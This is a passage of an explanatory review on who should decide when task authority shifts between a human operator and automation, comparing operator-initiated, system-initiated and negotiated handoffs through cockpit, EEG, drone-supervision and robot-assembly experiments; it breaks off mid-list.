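# Who should decide when authority shifts between a human overseer and an AI agent

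## The three ways to shift authority, and how they are compared

Authority over a task is the right to make decisions about it and carry it out at a given moment. When a person and a machine can both do the task, authority can pass from one to the other while the work goes on. A shift in either direction is called a handoff. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined handoffs since the 1970s, first in aircraft cockpits and later in control rooms, cars and software. Much of their work concerns which tasks a machine should take, and when. It also raises the question of who decides that a handoff takes place.

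For example, a ship's officer might be alone on the bridge at night, steering, answering engine-room alarms and balancing fuel between tanks. An autopilot could do the steering. Then the alarms start coming faster than she can read them.

In a human-initiated handoff, the autopilot takes over only when the operator presses a button. Researchers call such a system adaptable automation. The operator is unlikely to be in doubt about who is steering, because she has just made the switch herself. But to make it, she had to notice that she was falling behind, remember the autopilot and reach for it when she had the least attention to spare. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a literature review for the US Army, raises this objection to adaptable systems in cockpits, where setting the automation is one more task for a pilot who already has too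 many.

Under a system-initiated handoff, a software rule switches the steering between the officer and the autopilot. Researchers call this adaptive automation. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) sorts the triggers for such rules into events, measurements and models. An event rule might fire at the fifth alarm in a minute. It is the easiest to build, but the same five alarms may be much harder for one officer to cope with than for another. A measurement rule uses the officer's own heart rate or steering error, though a rule based on steering error cannot fire until the steering has got worse. A model tries to predict overload from what the officer has been doing, so its predictions depend on how accurately it represents her. All three spare her the decision, but they also make it possible for control of the steering to shift without her noticing.

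Under a negotiated handoff, one side proposes a shift in authority and the other side's answer decides whether it happens. For example, the autopilot might offer to take the helm through a message on the officer's screen. It could take over only if she presses yes, or after ten seconds unless she presses no. The screen might also let her give a standing permission, which covers all future actions of a kind. She could agree once to let the autopilot take the helm whenever alarms pile up during the night, and the scheme would then work like a system-initiated one until she withdraws the permission. The officer can also propose the handoff by asking the autopilot to take the helm, and the autopilot might decline because the sea is too rough for it.

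A further arrangement, mixed initiative, lets either side trigger a handoff without the other's agreement. Researchers have tested it on remote robots.

### Authority over the task, and authority over the handoff

Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, separate "control authority", the right to exercise a given share of control, from "control change authority", the right to alter the shares. A plainer name for the second is invocation authority, the right to decide that a handoff takes place. Someone can hold either kind of authority without the other. On a ship with a system-initiated autopilot, an officer may steer for most of the night without any invocation authority. If the officer instead has a button for switching control, they hold invocation authority even while the autopilot steers from midnight to dawn.

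*Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) similarly separates who performs a task from who has the final word on it. It contrasts two rules for the final word. Under management by consent, which the paper calls management by permission, the machine may act only after a human explicitly approves. Under management by exception, the machine acts unless the human stops it. Either rule can govern a single action as well as a handoff. Airline pilots have tried the consent rule on a machine's flight plans.

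The person who may give a task to the machine need not be the one who may take it back, so a claim that "the human decides" is incomplete unless it specifies the direction of the shift. Flemisch and colleagues describe how two human pilots manage this. The captain can take the controls at any time, whatever the co-pilot thinks, and the two mark the exchange with set words ("I take control", "You have it"). A ship could work similarly. The autopilot might need the officer's approval to take the helm, while she could take it back without approval by touching the wheel. The autopilot might also be free to stop steering when a sensor fails, which would return the helm to the officer at a moment she did not choose and may not be ready for. Feigh and colleagues observe that earlier work dealt mainly with what should switch automation on and much less with what should switch it off, although unexpected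 autopilot disengagements have caused aviation accidents.

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale of ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the human. Three levels of the simplified version concern handoffs. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the human. The two versions of the message on the officer's screen are examples of levels 5 and 6, and an autopilot that takes the helm and then lights a lamp is an example of level 7.

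Inagaki draws the line between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, the human keeps final authority. From level 6 upward, the design breaks the principle of human-centred automation, that a human operator must always have the last word. An officer who misses the message at level 5 goes on steering without help, but at level 6 she loses the helm without knowing it, because the system takes over unless she sees the message and vetoes the change within those ten seconds.

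Inagaki does not limit designers to level 5. He thinks it unwise to assume, without careful analysis, that the human must always have the last word, and he relies on a 1988 argument by the engineer William Rouse. Rouse argued that people need help most when they are least able to deal with the helper, since someone with enough attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no aid. If that is right, human-initiated handoffs will tend to fail in the situations that justify them. How often it is right, and how much attention a single button press takes, are questions for experiment.

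### From the Fitts list to adaptive automation

Early designers divided the labour once, before anyone used the system. Their best-known guide was a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited in 1951 for air navigation and traffic control. According to the list, people were better at noticing faint signals, improvising and exercising judgment, and the machines of the day were better at fast responses, routine repetition and deductive reasoning. A designer would permanently assign each function to whichever was better at it. But on the bridge at two in the morning, an officer who is the better helmsman on average may be the worse one for the next ten minutes. The idea of moving tasks during operation came from a US Air Force-sponsored project on artificial intelligence for cockpits at the University of Illinois, which Rouse dated to 1974. As Inagaki recounts, the investigators at first only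 wanted the technology to work. Then they found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. The Fitts list did not help resolve these conflicts, and Rouse later recalled asking why a task should belong to one performer when either could do it acceptably. A US Navy programme on "intelligent cockpits" later paid for much of the experimental work, according to Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*. The distinction between adaptable and adaptive systems came later still; Feigh and colleagues credit it to a 1994 work by Opperman. In 2013 Hancock and colleagues, several of whom had built the field, still listed the relative merits of the two among its unresolved issues.

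### What the experiments measure

The issue stayed open partly because the answer depends on what one measures. Inagaki describes a computer simulation, with no human participants, of the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant. He and two colleagues ran the procedure at levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish, while level 7 gave the best result on the operator's workload.

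Experiments with people usually use a desktop simulation of work like the officer's. The participant follows a moving target with a joystick, watches gauges and manages a resource such as fuel. The machine can take over one of these tasks, most often following the target. Researchers score each task and also measure the participant's state.

The most common of these is workload, the mental demand a task places on a person. Participants usually rate it themselves after a session, often on NASA-TLX, a questionnaire with separate scales for mental demand, physical demand, time demand, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. These ratings are easy to collect and to compare across studies. But they average over a whole session, so a scheme that makes forty minutes easier and one minute frightening can still score well.

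Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The definition in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) goes back to Mica Endsley, who calls these perception, comprehension and projection. Researchers often test it by freezing a simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking the person questions such as which tank is lowest, whether the ship is drifting off course and when it will have to turn. Researchers studying handoffs have reason to ask who is steering as well.

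A wrong answer to that last question can lead to a mode error, in which a person acts as if they had authority over a task that the machine controls, or the reverse. Inagaki gives an example with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the car ahead. A third car cuts in between them, and the driver doesn't brake because they believe the system has detected it. But the system is still measuring its distance to the original car, so braking for the third car is the driver's job. Inagaki suggests that designers list every pairing of the car the system is following with the car the driver thinks it is following, then trace how each mismatch could end in a collision. Experimenters can count mode errors directly, but serious ones are rare in a session of about an hour, and a low count may only mean that the session gave the participant no occasion to make one.

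Early experiments comparing the schemes gave mixed results. Inagaki reports a 1991 experiment in which participants did everything by hand, had the tracking automated throughout, or chose for themselves when to automate it. They managed the resource task most efficiently when they could choose. A 1993 comparison found a slight disadvantage when the computer switched the automation on itself instead of leaving the final decision to the human. But a 1994 study found human-initiated handoffs less useful when workload could jump without warning. Another 1993 study found that tired participants were less likely to switch the automation on even when they were supposed to, as Rouse's argument would predict.

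Results like the 1991 one are hard to interpret because participants who could choose may have benefited from the choice itself or from the automation coming on at better moments. A yoked control separates the two explanations. The experimenter records when one participant switches the automation on and off, then replays that schedule to a second participant who cannot control it. Both get the same help, so any difference between them should come from having the choice. However, a schedule that fitted the first person's busy moments may not fit the second person's, so the second may suffer from bad timing as well as lack of choice. A yoked control can therefore exaggerate the value of deciding for oneself.

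### Why the largest comparison does not settle the question

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies published between 2000 and 2025. Each compared automation that changed during the work with fixed automation or with none. Johnson expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages in units of the spread among individuals. The estimates favoured changing automation on every outcome with enough data to pool:

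| Outcome | Pooled effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | about 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | about 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Reduction in workload | about 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | about 0.40 | wider; no figures given |

An effect of 0.5 means, roughly, that the average participant with changing automation reported a lower workload than 69% of the comparison group. The figures are rounded and Johnson does not list the 35 studies, so other researchers cannot easily check the figures. The direction of the effect is still plausible, and it supports the 1974 project's basic idea that letting tasks move helps.

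Johnson's pooled effects do not show who should shift authority, because Johnson put studies with "system-initiated or user-initiated switching" on the same side of the comparison. If human-initiated handoffs improved performance by 0.6 and system-initiated ones by 0.1, with equal weight in the pool, the combined figure would be 0.35. It would be the same if the two numbers were swapped. Johnson coded each study for who held the authority to switch, but gives no separate estimate for each arrangement. The paper recommends mixed initiative with a fast human override. That may be good advice, but it rests on a reading of individual studies, and the pooled effects do not test it.

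Terminology also complicates the comparison. Vogl and colleagues class an ordinary autopilot as static automation, even though the pilot switches it on and off, because the system does not adjust itself to conditions. Under the definitions used here, that pilot is making human-initiated handoffs. A study that followed their usage could therefore include human-initiated handoffs in its "fixed" comparison group.

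Johnson cites two studies by Jürgen Sauer and colleagues, from 2012 and 2013, that compare the schemes directly. Under high stress, participants who controlled the switching worked more actively and felt more confident than those whose automation switched itself. Automation that stepped in when performance dropped sometimes left people more tired and anxious, perhaps because it felt like a reprimand. In a low-stress setting, though, the 2012 study found no clear advantage for any scheme on the main task.

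### When oversight is meaningful

None of these measures alone shows whether the officer is still in charge, so a separate test is useful. Oversight is meaningful if and only if the overseer knows what authority the machine holds, can judge a proposed change to it, and can refuse or reverse the change in time. The National Academies list a similar definition of meaningful human control, which includes the ability to make "timely, informed choices" but also ties those choices to the best possible operational outcomes. The three-part test leaves outcomes out because a system can perform very well while its overseer understands less and less of what it is doing.

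There is evidence that this happens. The National Academies describe a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results when it works but makes people more dependent on it, so they may do worse when it fails. They also quote Endsley's "automation conundrum", that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. However, in the review by Hancock and colleagues, Christopher Wickens reports a 2010 analysis in which more automation did not necessarily make people worse at handling failures, and he suggests that clear displays and training can protect them. Good routine performance does not show whether that protection is in place.

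Suppose the ship's autopilot always takes the helm at the right moment but without any signal. The ship keeps a straighter course than ever, the officer's workload falls, and her steering scores rise. She still fails the first condition because she does not know who is steering. An officer who gets a clear request every time but presses yes without reading it has level 5 approval and fails the second condition.

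The third condition can fail even when the overseer knows what the machine is doing. In 1994 an Airbus A300-600R crashed at Nagoya in Japan. During the approach, the pilot had unintentionally commanded a go-around, a climb to abandon the landing. According to Inagaki, the pilot knew the autopilot was in go-around mode and still wanted to land, but did not follow the procedure for cancelling the mode. When the pilot pushed to descend, the autopilot treated the push as a disturbance and countered it with a stronger command to climb.

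## A button or a brain signal: two experiments on the cost of deciding

If people need help most when they have the least attention to spare, as Rouse argued, having to ask for it should add to their burden. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, tried to measure that burden in two experiments for NASA. In one, a computer took over a task according to the participant's brain activity. In the other, participants pressed a key when they wanted help. The researchers expected better results from the brain-based system because it would follow a person's state closely without requiring them to do anything.

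Each experiment had 36 participants, after four of the original 40 undergraduates were excluded because they could not manage the tasks. Participants completed three 15-minute sessions of the usual desktop simulation, tracking a drifting circle with a joystick, holding two fuel tanks at 2,500 gallons and watching four gauges. A computer corrected most gauge faults but missed either 10% or 35% of them, and the participant had ten seconds to catch each one it missed. Only the tracking task switched between person and computer. Half the participants in each experiment were yoked controls, whose handoffs followed another participant's schedule.

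### Letting a brain signal decide

The brain signal came from electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Software split the signal into frequency bands and calculated an engagement index:

engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

Beta is the share of the signal's power between 13 and 22 cycles per second, and it tends to rise when a person is alert. Alpha (8 to 13) and theta (4 to 8) tend to rise with relaxation or drowsiness. If beta made up 30% of the power and alpha and theta together made up 60%, the index would be 10. Freeman (1995) had earlier tried this ratio alongside two simpler ones, beta/alpha and 1/alpha, as a trigger for switching a tracking task.

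The software recalculated the index every two seconds from the last 20 seconds of signal and compared it with the participant's average during a practice session. The computer took over the tracking when engagement rose above that baseline and gave the joystick back when it fell below. This rule keeps engagement near the baseline if, as assumed, manual tracking raises engagement and automation lowers it. Periods of automation lasted ten seconds on average, and participants could not start or end them themselves.

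The EEG group did not do significantly better than its controls at tracking, fuel management or catching gauge faults, and its workload ratings were not significantly lower. This counts against the brain signal, because the controls' automation came on at times matched to someone else's brain activity. Earlier studies had found better tracking with the method, but Bailey and colleagues explain that some of them had compared it with a reversed rule, which drove engagement to extremes. Doing better than that rule does not show that EEG timing is better than an arbitrary schedule.

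The one encouraging result was in situation awareness, measured by asking participants after each session to recall the readings of five displays from around the edge of the screen. Before the experiment, a questionnaire on attitudes to everyday automated devices had sorted them into high and low "complacency potential", a tendency to trust automation and stop checking it. Complacent participants recalled 54.5% of the readings and the others 73.3%. The gap appeared mainly among the controls, and complacent participants whose handoffs followed their own EEG did about as well as everyone else.

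Follow-up statistical tests showed that complacent controls did worse than the two less complacent groups. The researchers report no significant difference between complacent controls and complacent EEG users, a difference that would show the EEG had helped. Each of these groups had about nine people, who answered 15 questions each. These results support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that a brain-based system may protect people who are prone to complacency.

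The questions also covered only the first part of situation awareness, noticing what the instruments read. One of the displays was an autopilot indicator, but it followed a script and was unrelated to the tracking task. The researchers did not test whether participants knew who was doing the tracking at any moment, so the experiment cannot show whether an overseer could keep track of who is in control when handoffs are this frequent.

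### Ten seconds of help at a time

In the other experiment, participants could press the spacebar to automate the tracking for ten seconds, after which the joystick worked again. The researchers chose ten seconds to match the average spell of automation in the EEG experiment. Participants were told to press the spacebar when they felt their performance slipping, as often as they needed.

| Average score | EEG group | EEG controls | Key group | Key controls |
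|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |
| Fuel-management error | 159.8 | 146.3 | 182.8 | 127.7 |
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Missed gauge faults caught | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Display readings recalled | 68% | 61% | 64% | 71% |

Only two of the differences between a group and its own controls were statistically significant, and in both the key group did worse. Its workload was 21% higher than its controls' (the NASA report's text gives about 17%, which is the difference divided by the higher score), and its fuel-management error was 43% higher. The key group did not track better either, although tracking was the task its members could hand over. It had these results even though a yoked comparison tends to favour the person who chooses.

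Bailey and colleagues argue that deciding when to delegate is itself a task. To use the key well, a participant has to watch their own tracking, judge whether it has slipped far enough to need help, and then press it, while managing fuel and checking gauges. They draw on Daniel Kahneman's theory that attention is limited, so any attention given to this decision must be taken from the other tasks.

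Most participants rarely used the key, which lends some support to this account. They typically pressed the spacebar 19 times in 45 minutes and had the tracking automated for about 7% of that time, or roughly three minutes. Those presses took little effort, so if the key caused the extra workload, most of it probably came from watching for the right moment to press. Other researchers have tried to remove the need to watch for that moment by having the machine prompt the operator.

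The higher ratings may also reflect disappointment. NASA-TLX includes frustration and self-rated performance, and people who could have called for help but let the tanks drift may judge themselves more harshly than people who had no say. The researchers published only total scores, so we can't tell how much of the 13-point gap came from mental demand and how much from disappointment.

### People in trouble may press more

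The researchers also found that participants who switched more often tracked worse and reported a higher workload. The number of switches accounted for 69% of the variation in tracking error and 29% of the variation in workload. The researchers took this as further evidence that invoking automation uses attention. But they had told participants to press the button when their performance slipped, so poor trackers would have pressed it more often even if pressing it took no attention.

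The calculation also counts 18 people as 54 data points, apparently by treating each person's three sessions as separate, even though participants rated their workload only once, at the end. Both relationships would probably still appear in a stricter analysis, but they are less certain than they look. The comparison with yoked controls is better evidence, because a control given a struggling partner's schedule does not also have the partner's poor tracking.

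An experiment from the US Navy's programme on intelligent cockpits shows that struggling people do sometimes ask for more help. *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) collects seven papers from the programme, including two of the 1993 studies mentioned earlier. In one of them, Harris, Hancock and Arthur gave eight students a similar set of tasks for 100 minutes. During two 20-minute periods, the students could automate the tracking by pressing a button on the joystick.

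In the first period, the students with the largest fuel errors used the automation most, as one would expect if people press the button more when they are struggling. By the second period, the students reported being more tired, and their average fuel error had more than doubled, from 522 to 1,178 gallons. The students with the largest errors now rarely used the automation. Average use also fell, from 280 seconds to 168, but this drop was not statistically significant, given only eight students and wide differences between them. The sample is tiny, but the pattern is worrying for any scheme that relies on the operator to ask for help. The researchers suggested that when pilots are tired, the automation should respond to other triggers as well as to their requests.

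### Did the brain signal help, or the absence of a decision?

Bailey and colleagues also compared the EEG group with the key group. Workload was 20% lower with the EEG system, and that was the only significant difference. The groups came from separate experiments and differed in more than the method of switching. The EEG group wore electrodes, unlike the key group, which had its own instructions about when to call for automation. Still, the two control groups gave similar workload ratings (63.3 and 60.5), which makes it less likely that differences between the volunteers explain the result.

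Those control groups also suggest that the EEG system's low workload may have had little to do with EEG. Participants whose switching followed a stranger's key presses reported about the same workload as participants whose own brain signals controlled it. Nobody in the EEG group or the two control groups had to decide when to switch, so a timer might have reduced workload just as much.

An experiment in the Navy programme also found that a handoff helped and that measuring the person first added little. Participants had to back up an unreliable automatic gauge monitor, and caught only about a third of the faults it missed. Some of them then monitored the gauges manually for ten minutes. Right afterwards they caught about 60% of the missed faults, against about 30% for those who had the automation throughout. The benefit faded over the following half hour. It was about the same whether the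 computer returned the task to everyone at a set time or only to people whose monitoring had been poor.

The published version of the EEG and key experiments, *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, 2006), is more favourable to the brain signal than the NASA version. Its abstract reports that participants using the EEG system had better awareness of the gauge settings and a lower workload than those using the key. In the NASA version, the awareness scores were 68% and 64%, a difference of about half a question per person, which was not significant. The researchers may have scored or analysed the answers differently for publication. Until that is clear, the workload result deserves more confidence because it appears in both versions.

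Researchers have since taken brain-based triggers outdoors. Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues (2012), in *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System*, tested a wearable system for soldiers on foot that estimated their mental state from brain and heart sensors. It managed incoming messages according to their priority and the soldier's workload. A busy soldier might welcome not having to decide which messages can wait. But if the sensors wrongly indicate overload, the soldier may not know to ask for a message that the system has held back.

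### When each decision buys more help

The ten-second limit is the strongest reason not to treat the key experiment as a verdict on human-initiated handoffs. A ship's officer who hands the helm to an autopilot expects it to keep steering until she takes it back. If it switched off every ten seconds, she might reasonably decide that steering herself was less trouble. The heaviest users automated the tracking for up to 40% of the time, which would have taken about 108 key presses, or one every 25 seconds. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that longer periods, or periods whose length the operator chooses, might work better.

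The Navy programme had already tried longer spells of automation. In a paper in Morrison's collection, Hilburn, Molloy, Wong and Parasuraman describe an experiment in which each press, or each decision by the computer, automated the tracking for two minutes, twelve times as long as in the key experiment. Each participant worked through two 20-minute sessions with control over the switching and two without. In the sessions without control, the computer replayed another participant's schedule and displayed a warning on the screen just before each handoff.

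The automation slightly worsened performance across the tasks under both arrangements, but less so when the participant decided. The key experiment found the reverse on fuel management. Perhaps two minutes of help is worth the trouble of asking for it, and good timing matters more when the help lasts longer. The evidence for this is thin. The researchers called their analysis preliminary and reported neither a sample size nor workload ratings for the experiment. Performance also got worse as the number of switches rose, but this may again mean only that people in trouble switch more.

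Their next experiment tested letting participants refuse a handoff. The computer monitored the gauges, with the participant as backup, and returned the job to participants whose detection rate had fallen below 57%. Some had to take the job back, while others could override the computer and leave the automation on. Early results showed no clear advantage for either arrangement. If the full analysis confirmed this, designers could give operators a veto without losing the benefit of the handoff. The researchers also suggested that it might be best for the machine to decide when people are overloaded and for the human to decide when things are calm.

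### A robot whose speed either side could set

Deciding can also have a downside in undemanding work. Berretta and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*, had people assemble four gearboxes each with a real robot arm. The robot held each gear while the participant inserted a shaft and bearings, and later it placed screws for the participant to fasten from below. The experiment varied control over the robot's speed, so it concerns authority over how a shared task runs more than the handoff of a whole task.

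Ten participants worked with a robot that always moved at 65% of its maximum speed. Eleven could use buttons to set the speed to 30%, 65% or 100%. For the remaining six, a camera measured the distance between the robot and the person's head and hands five times a second. The robot moved at full speed when they were more than 75 centimetres away, slowed as they came closer, and stopped at 25 centimetres.

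Participants with the buttons rated the demands of the task at 2.52 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.83 for the camera group and 1.70 for the fixed-speed group. Only the difference between the buttons and the fixed speed was significant. This agrees with the key experiment, and operator control has also raised workload in some drone simulations. Berretta and colleagues suggest that a person with the buttons has to keep stepping back from the work to ask whether the speed is right, which is similar to the explanation in the NASA report.

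But the demands were low in every group, and they fell with practice. The button group's average fell from 3.09 on the first gearbox to 1.73 on the fourth, compared with 1.4 for the fixed-speed group on the fourth. Participants in the button group changed the speed only about once per gearbox, and most soon turned it up to the maximum, where it stayed until they changed it. Much of the effort of deciding may therefore come while people are still finding a setting they like. Participants in the key experiment could not settle on one, because every choice expired after ten seconds.

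The camera group reported the deepest absorption in the work, at 8.46 on an 11-point scale, against 6.91 with the buttons and 4.68 at fixed speed. Its robot also finished fastest, averaging 320 seconds per gearbox, against 381 with the buttons and 446 at fixed speed. The researchers call this comparison somewhat unfair because the fixed-speed robot could not have gone any faster. The groups did not differ significantly in how intelligent or safe they found the robot, and after four gearboxes their trust in it was almost the same. But with only six people in the camera group, the experiment could easily have missed real differences.

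More surprisingly, participants with the buttons felt hardly more in control than those with the camera. On a five-point scale, ratings of autonomy averaged 2.45 with the buttons, 2.22 with the camera and 1.17 at fixed speed. Berretta and colleagues suggest that the camera group learned how the robot responded to their movements and so controlled it indirectly. This control was limited, because they could slow the robot by leaning towards it but could not make it work slowly while they stood back.

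The researchers recruited 31 people and excluded four who failed a check that asked whether the robot's speed had been fixed, automatic or theirs to change. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how each arrangement feels to people who understand it. But those four matter a good deal for oversight, because they had worked on four gearboxes beside the robot and apparently could not tell who or what was setting its speed.

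## Drones and remote robots: operator control, machine control and both

The participants in the gearbox experiment each worked with one robot, within arm's reach. Someone who supervises several drones from a desk has more automation to track and sees the vehicles only on a screen. The US Air Force wanted one person to be able to do this job from a single workstation. Between 2008 and 2013, its research laboratory ran a series of simulations on how much of the work to automate and who should decide. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises the series.

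### Who sets the level of automation?

One experiment in the series, by Kidwell, Calhoun, Ruff and Parasuraman (2012), compared human-initiated with system-initiated changes. Participants supervised several simulated drones and analysed the images they sent back, among other tasks. In some trials, participants could use an on-screen window to change how much of the image analysis the software did. They could choose between management by consent, at a middle level, and management by exception, at the highest. In other trials, the software changed the level according to the participants' performance.

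When participants set the level of automation themselves, they were slightly better at a separate task, noticing unexpected changes, but took slightly longer to analyse the images. Kidwell and colleagues reported that this control raised participants' workload and made them more confident in their decisions. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that delegating work keeps people involved and alert, but that managing the automation takes effort. The key presses in the NASA experiment seemed to require the same effort without providing that benefit.

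That benefit may be small. Ruff and Calhoun call both differences slight and don't report the scores or the number of participants. The two schemes may also have given participants different amounts of automation. If people chose lower levels of automation than the software would have, they may have noticed more changes because they were doing more of the work, rather than because they chose the level themselves.

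Personality seems to have influenced what people chose. Highly extraverted participants tended to pick the highest level, where they had to respond only to veto an action, while less extraverted participants picked the level that required their consent. The correlation was very strong, and if it holds up, two operators with the same job could set different rules for the same machine for reasons unrelated to its reliability. But another experiment in the series, with 12 participants, found that the links between personality and performance varied from task to task, so the result needs to be replicated.

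### How a performance rule can keep automation high

The laboratory had earlier had trouble with rules that set the level by performance. The first version of its software raised or lowered the automation of the image task according to participants' scores on five kinds of task. Participants did better with this rule than with a constant level, preferred it, and felt it reduced their workload. However, the software raised the level more often than it lowered it. It lowered the level only when a participant performed well enough to pass a threshold, which was hard to do at a high level because the automation had already made scores good.

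Authority over the image task therefore drifted towards the machine, although nobody had decided it should. The researchers responded by making reductions in automation easier to trigger than increases. Participants then spent more time at lower levels of automation, and their image analysis was still faster and more accurate than with a constant level. When the system initiates the shifts, as it did here, whoever sets the thresholds strongly influences how much authority the operator has. Johnson adds that switching triggered by performance can erode trust and make it harder for people to maintain their skills when it is opaque or badly timed.

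Frequent changes might also leave operators unsure what the machine is doing. In other experiments in the series, participants first assigned new imaging jobs to the drones and then re-routed the drones to carry them out. The researchers set the automation of each step to low or high, and participants performed better when the two levels were similar than when they differed. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to mode errors. They warn that raising the automation of one task to relieve an overloaded operator may do more harm than good if it causes such confusion.

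### Help for people who miss what is happening

The best-documented evidence for system-initiated help with drones comes from an experiment for the US Army. For *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) had 16 people supervise one aircraft and one ground vehicle in simulated five-minute missions. Participants had six seconds to identify each target the aircraft found. They also had to restart or re-route the ground vehicle when it stopped, acknowledge radio calls addressed to them, and answer questions such as whether a given sector contained enemy troops.

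The researchers used a further task to decide who needed help. Eight times per mission, an icon on the map jumped to a new position without warning, and participants pressed the space bar if they noticed. Halfway through the mission, after four jumps, if the participant had caught fewer than half, the software turned on an automated system that identified targets for the rest of the mission. A spoken and written message announced the change. In a second condition, the same system came on halfway through for everyone, and in a third it never came on.

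| Average result | No automated help | Help for everyone | Help triggered by performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon jumps noticed, second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly, second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of help were clearly better than none. Performance-triggered help beat help for everyone on icon jumps and workload, but the difference on the awareness questions was not significant. The icon-jump score rose from 42.9% to 57.8%, a relative gain of about 35%, though the paper gives it as 54% in one place and 34% in another. Participants also answered more radio calls correctly with performance-triggered help. Parasuraman and colleagues credit the trigger with giving people help when they needed it.

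But the trigger hardly ever left participants without help. In a preliminary experiment, people had noticed only 13% of icon jumps when a warning bar was flashing elsewhere on the screen and 35% when it was not, so most people would fall below a threshold of half. The 16 participants each completed four missions with the performance trigger, and the automated system came on in 60 of those 64 missions. In those 60, participants received the same help at the same point as they did when it came on for everyone. The researchers also report that excluding the people who had not needed help did not change the statistical results.

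Better targeting therefore cannot explain most of the advantage. Participants may have responded differently to help when they knew their own performance had triggered it, but the paper does not report whether they knew which rule was in use. The advantage may also be partly due to chance, since there were only 16 participants.

The researchers also point out that help brought 13 people who had missed the threshold up to the level of the three who had passed it. Some of this levelling would have happened without the help. Catching two jumps out of four instead of one can be luck, and people who were unlucky in the first half of a mission would tend to do better in the second.

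The experiment shows that software can take over a task partway through without reducing the supervisor's awareness of the situation, at least when the software announces the change and the supervisor still has to use the results. It does not show that a software trigger is better than a human one, because participants could never request the help themselves.

### Was it the trigger, or just the change?

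The Air Force researchers suspected that their performance rule might have worked because any change in the level of automation might make people more alert. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested this with 24 people in two groups. For one group, the level of automation on the image task changed with performance. For the other, it changed after set amounts of time, about as often as it had in an earlier experiment with the performance rule.

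The two groups did not differ significantly in performance. This result would be expected if timing the changes according to performance adds little, and it agrees with the Navy's gauge-monitoring experiment. But with 24 people, this experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate difference.

The comparison was also flawed because the level changed significantly more often in the performance group, so the groups differed in more than what caused the changes. If changes are tiring or confusing, the extra ones could have cancelled out a benefit from better timing. Ruff and colleagues recommend a yoked design, which would remove the difference in the number of changes.

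### The argument for putting the operator first

Calhoun, who managed the drone project for the Air Force laboratory, later sided with human-initiated control in *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (Calhoun, 2022). The paper's subtitle places this approach at the forefront of human-automation teaming. Experiments from Calhoun's laboratory and earlier work by others provide premises for this view.

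A manager can hand an assistant a whole project or one step of it, say how to do it or leave that open, and take it back later. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, observe that relationships with automation are rarely this flexible. They argue that delegating to automation the way people delegate to each other can avoid many of the problems of both fixed and system-initiated automation. They say it can also improve situation awareness, balance workload and lead to more accurate use of the automation.

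A second premise is that making the decision keeps the operator engaged. The support for this is Kidwell and colleagues' finding that people noticed slightly more changes when they set the level themselves. That finding has the weaknesses already described.

People who change a setting themselves are also probably less often wrong about what it is, although an operator who set a level twenty minutes ago may have forgotten it. The drone experiments on mode errors show that such mistakes can hurt performance. They don't show that choosing the level prevents these mistakes, because the researchers chose the levels for everyone.

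Letting software decide when people need help might be worth some loss of engagement and awareness if it could pick those moments reliably. But neither the 2013 follow-up nor the comparison of the brain signal with its yoked controls found an advantage from automatic timing. Designers of automatic triggers therefore still have to show that their triggers help, although better ones may exist.

Finally, deciding who should have control must take less effort than it saves. The Air Force has worked on this with an interface that lets an operator switch between several ways of controlling a drone. The operator can fly it by hand or call a "play", a spoken command that starts planning for a series of automated tasks. Between these extremes, the operator can use the stick and throttle to shape a line on the map for the drone to follow. Constructing such a path typically took less than a minute,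 and the researchers estimated that it would save about 90% of the time the operator would otherwise spend flying the drone.

Nineteen drone operators who saw the interface found the approach promising, though later users wanted it to be more flexible and easier to use. Neither the ratings nor the time estimate came from a comparison with a system that makes the decision for the operator.

If all of these premises hold, operators should normally decide when to hand over a task, provided they choose reasonably well. Several experiments give reason to doubt that they do.

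### Wanting control and using it well

Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, asked 36 students to pick out short lines on a screen and short tones in their headphones from slightly longer ones. A machine that was right 90% of the time could help. The students could choose among four arrangements and switch whenever they liked:

- They could do everything by hand.
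- They could answer first, see the machine's answer, and then change their own.
- They could let the machine answer and veto its decisions within three seconds.
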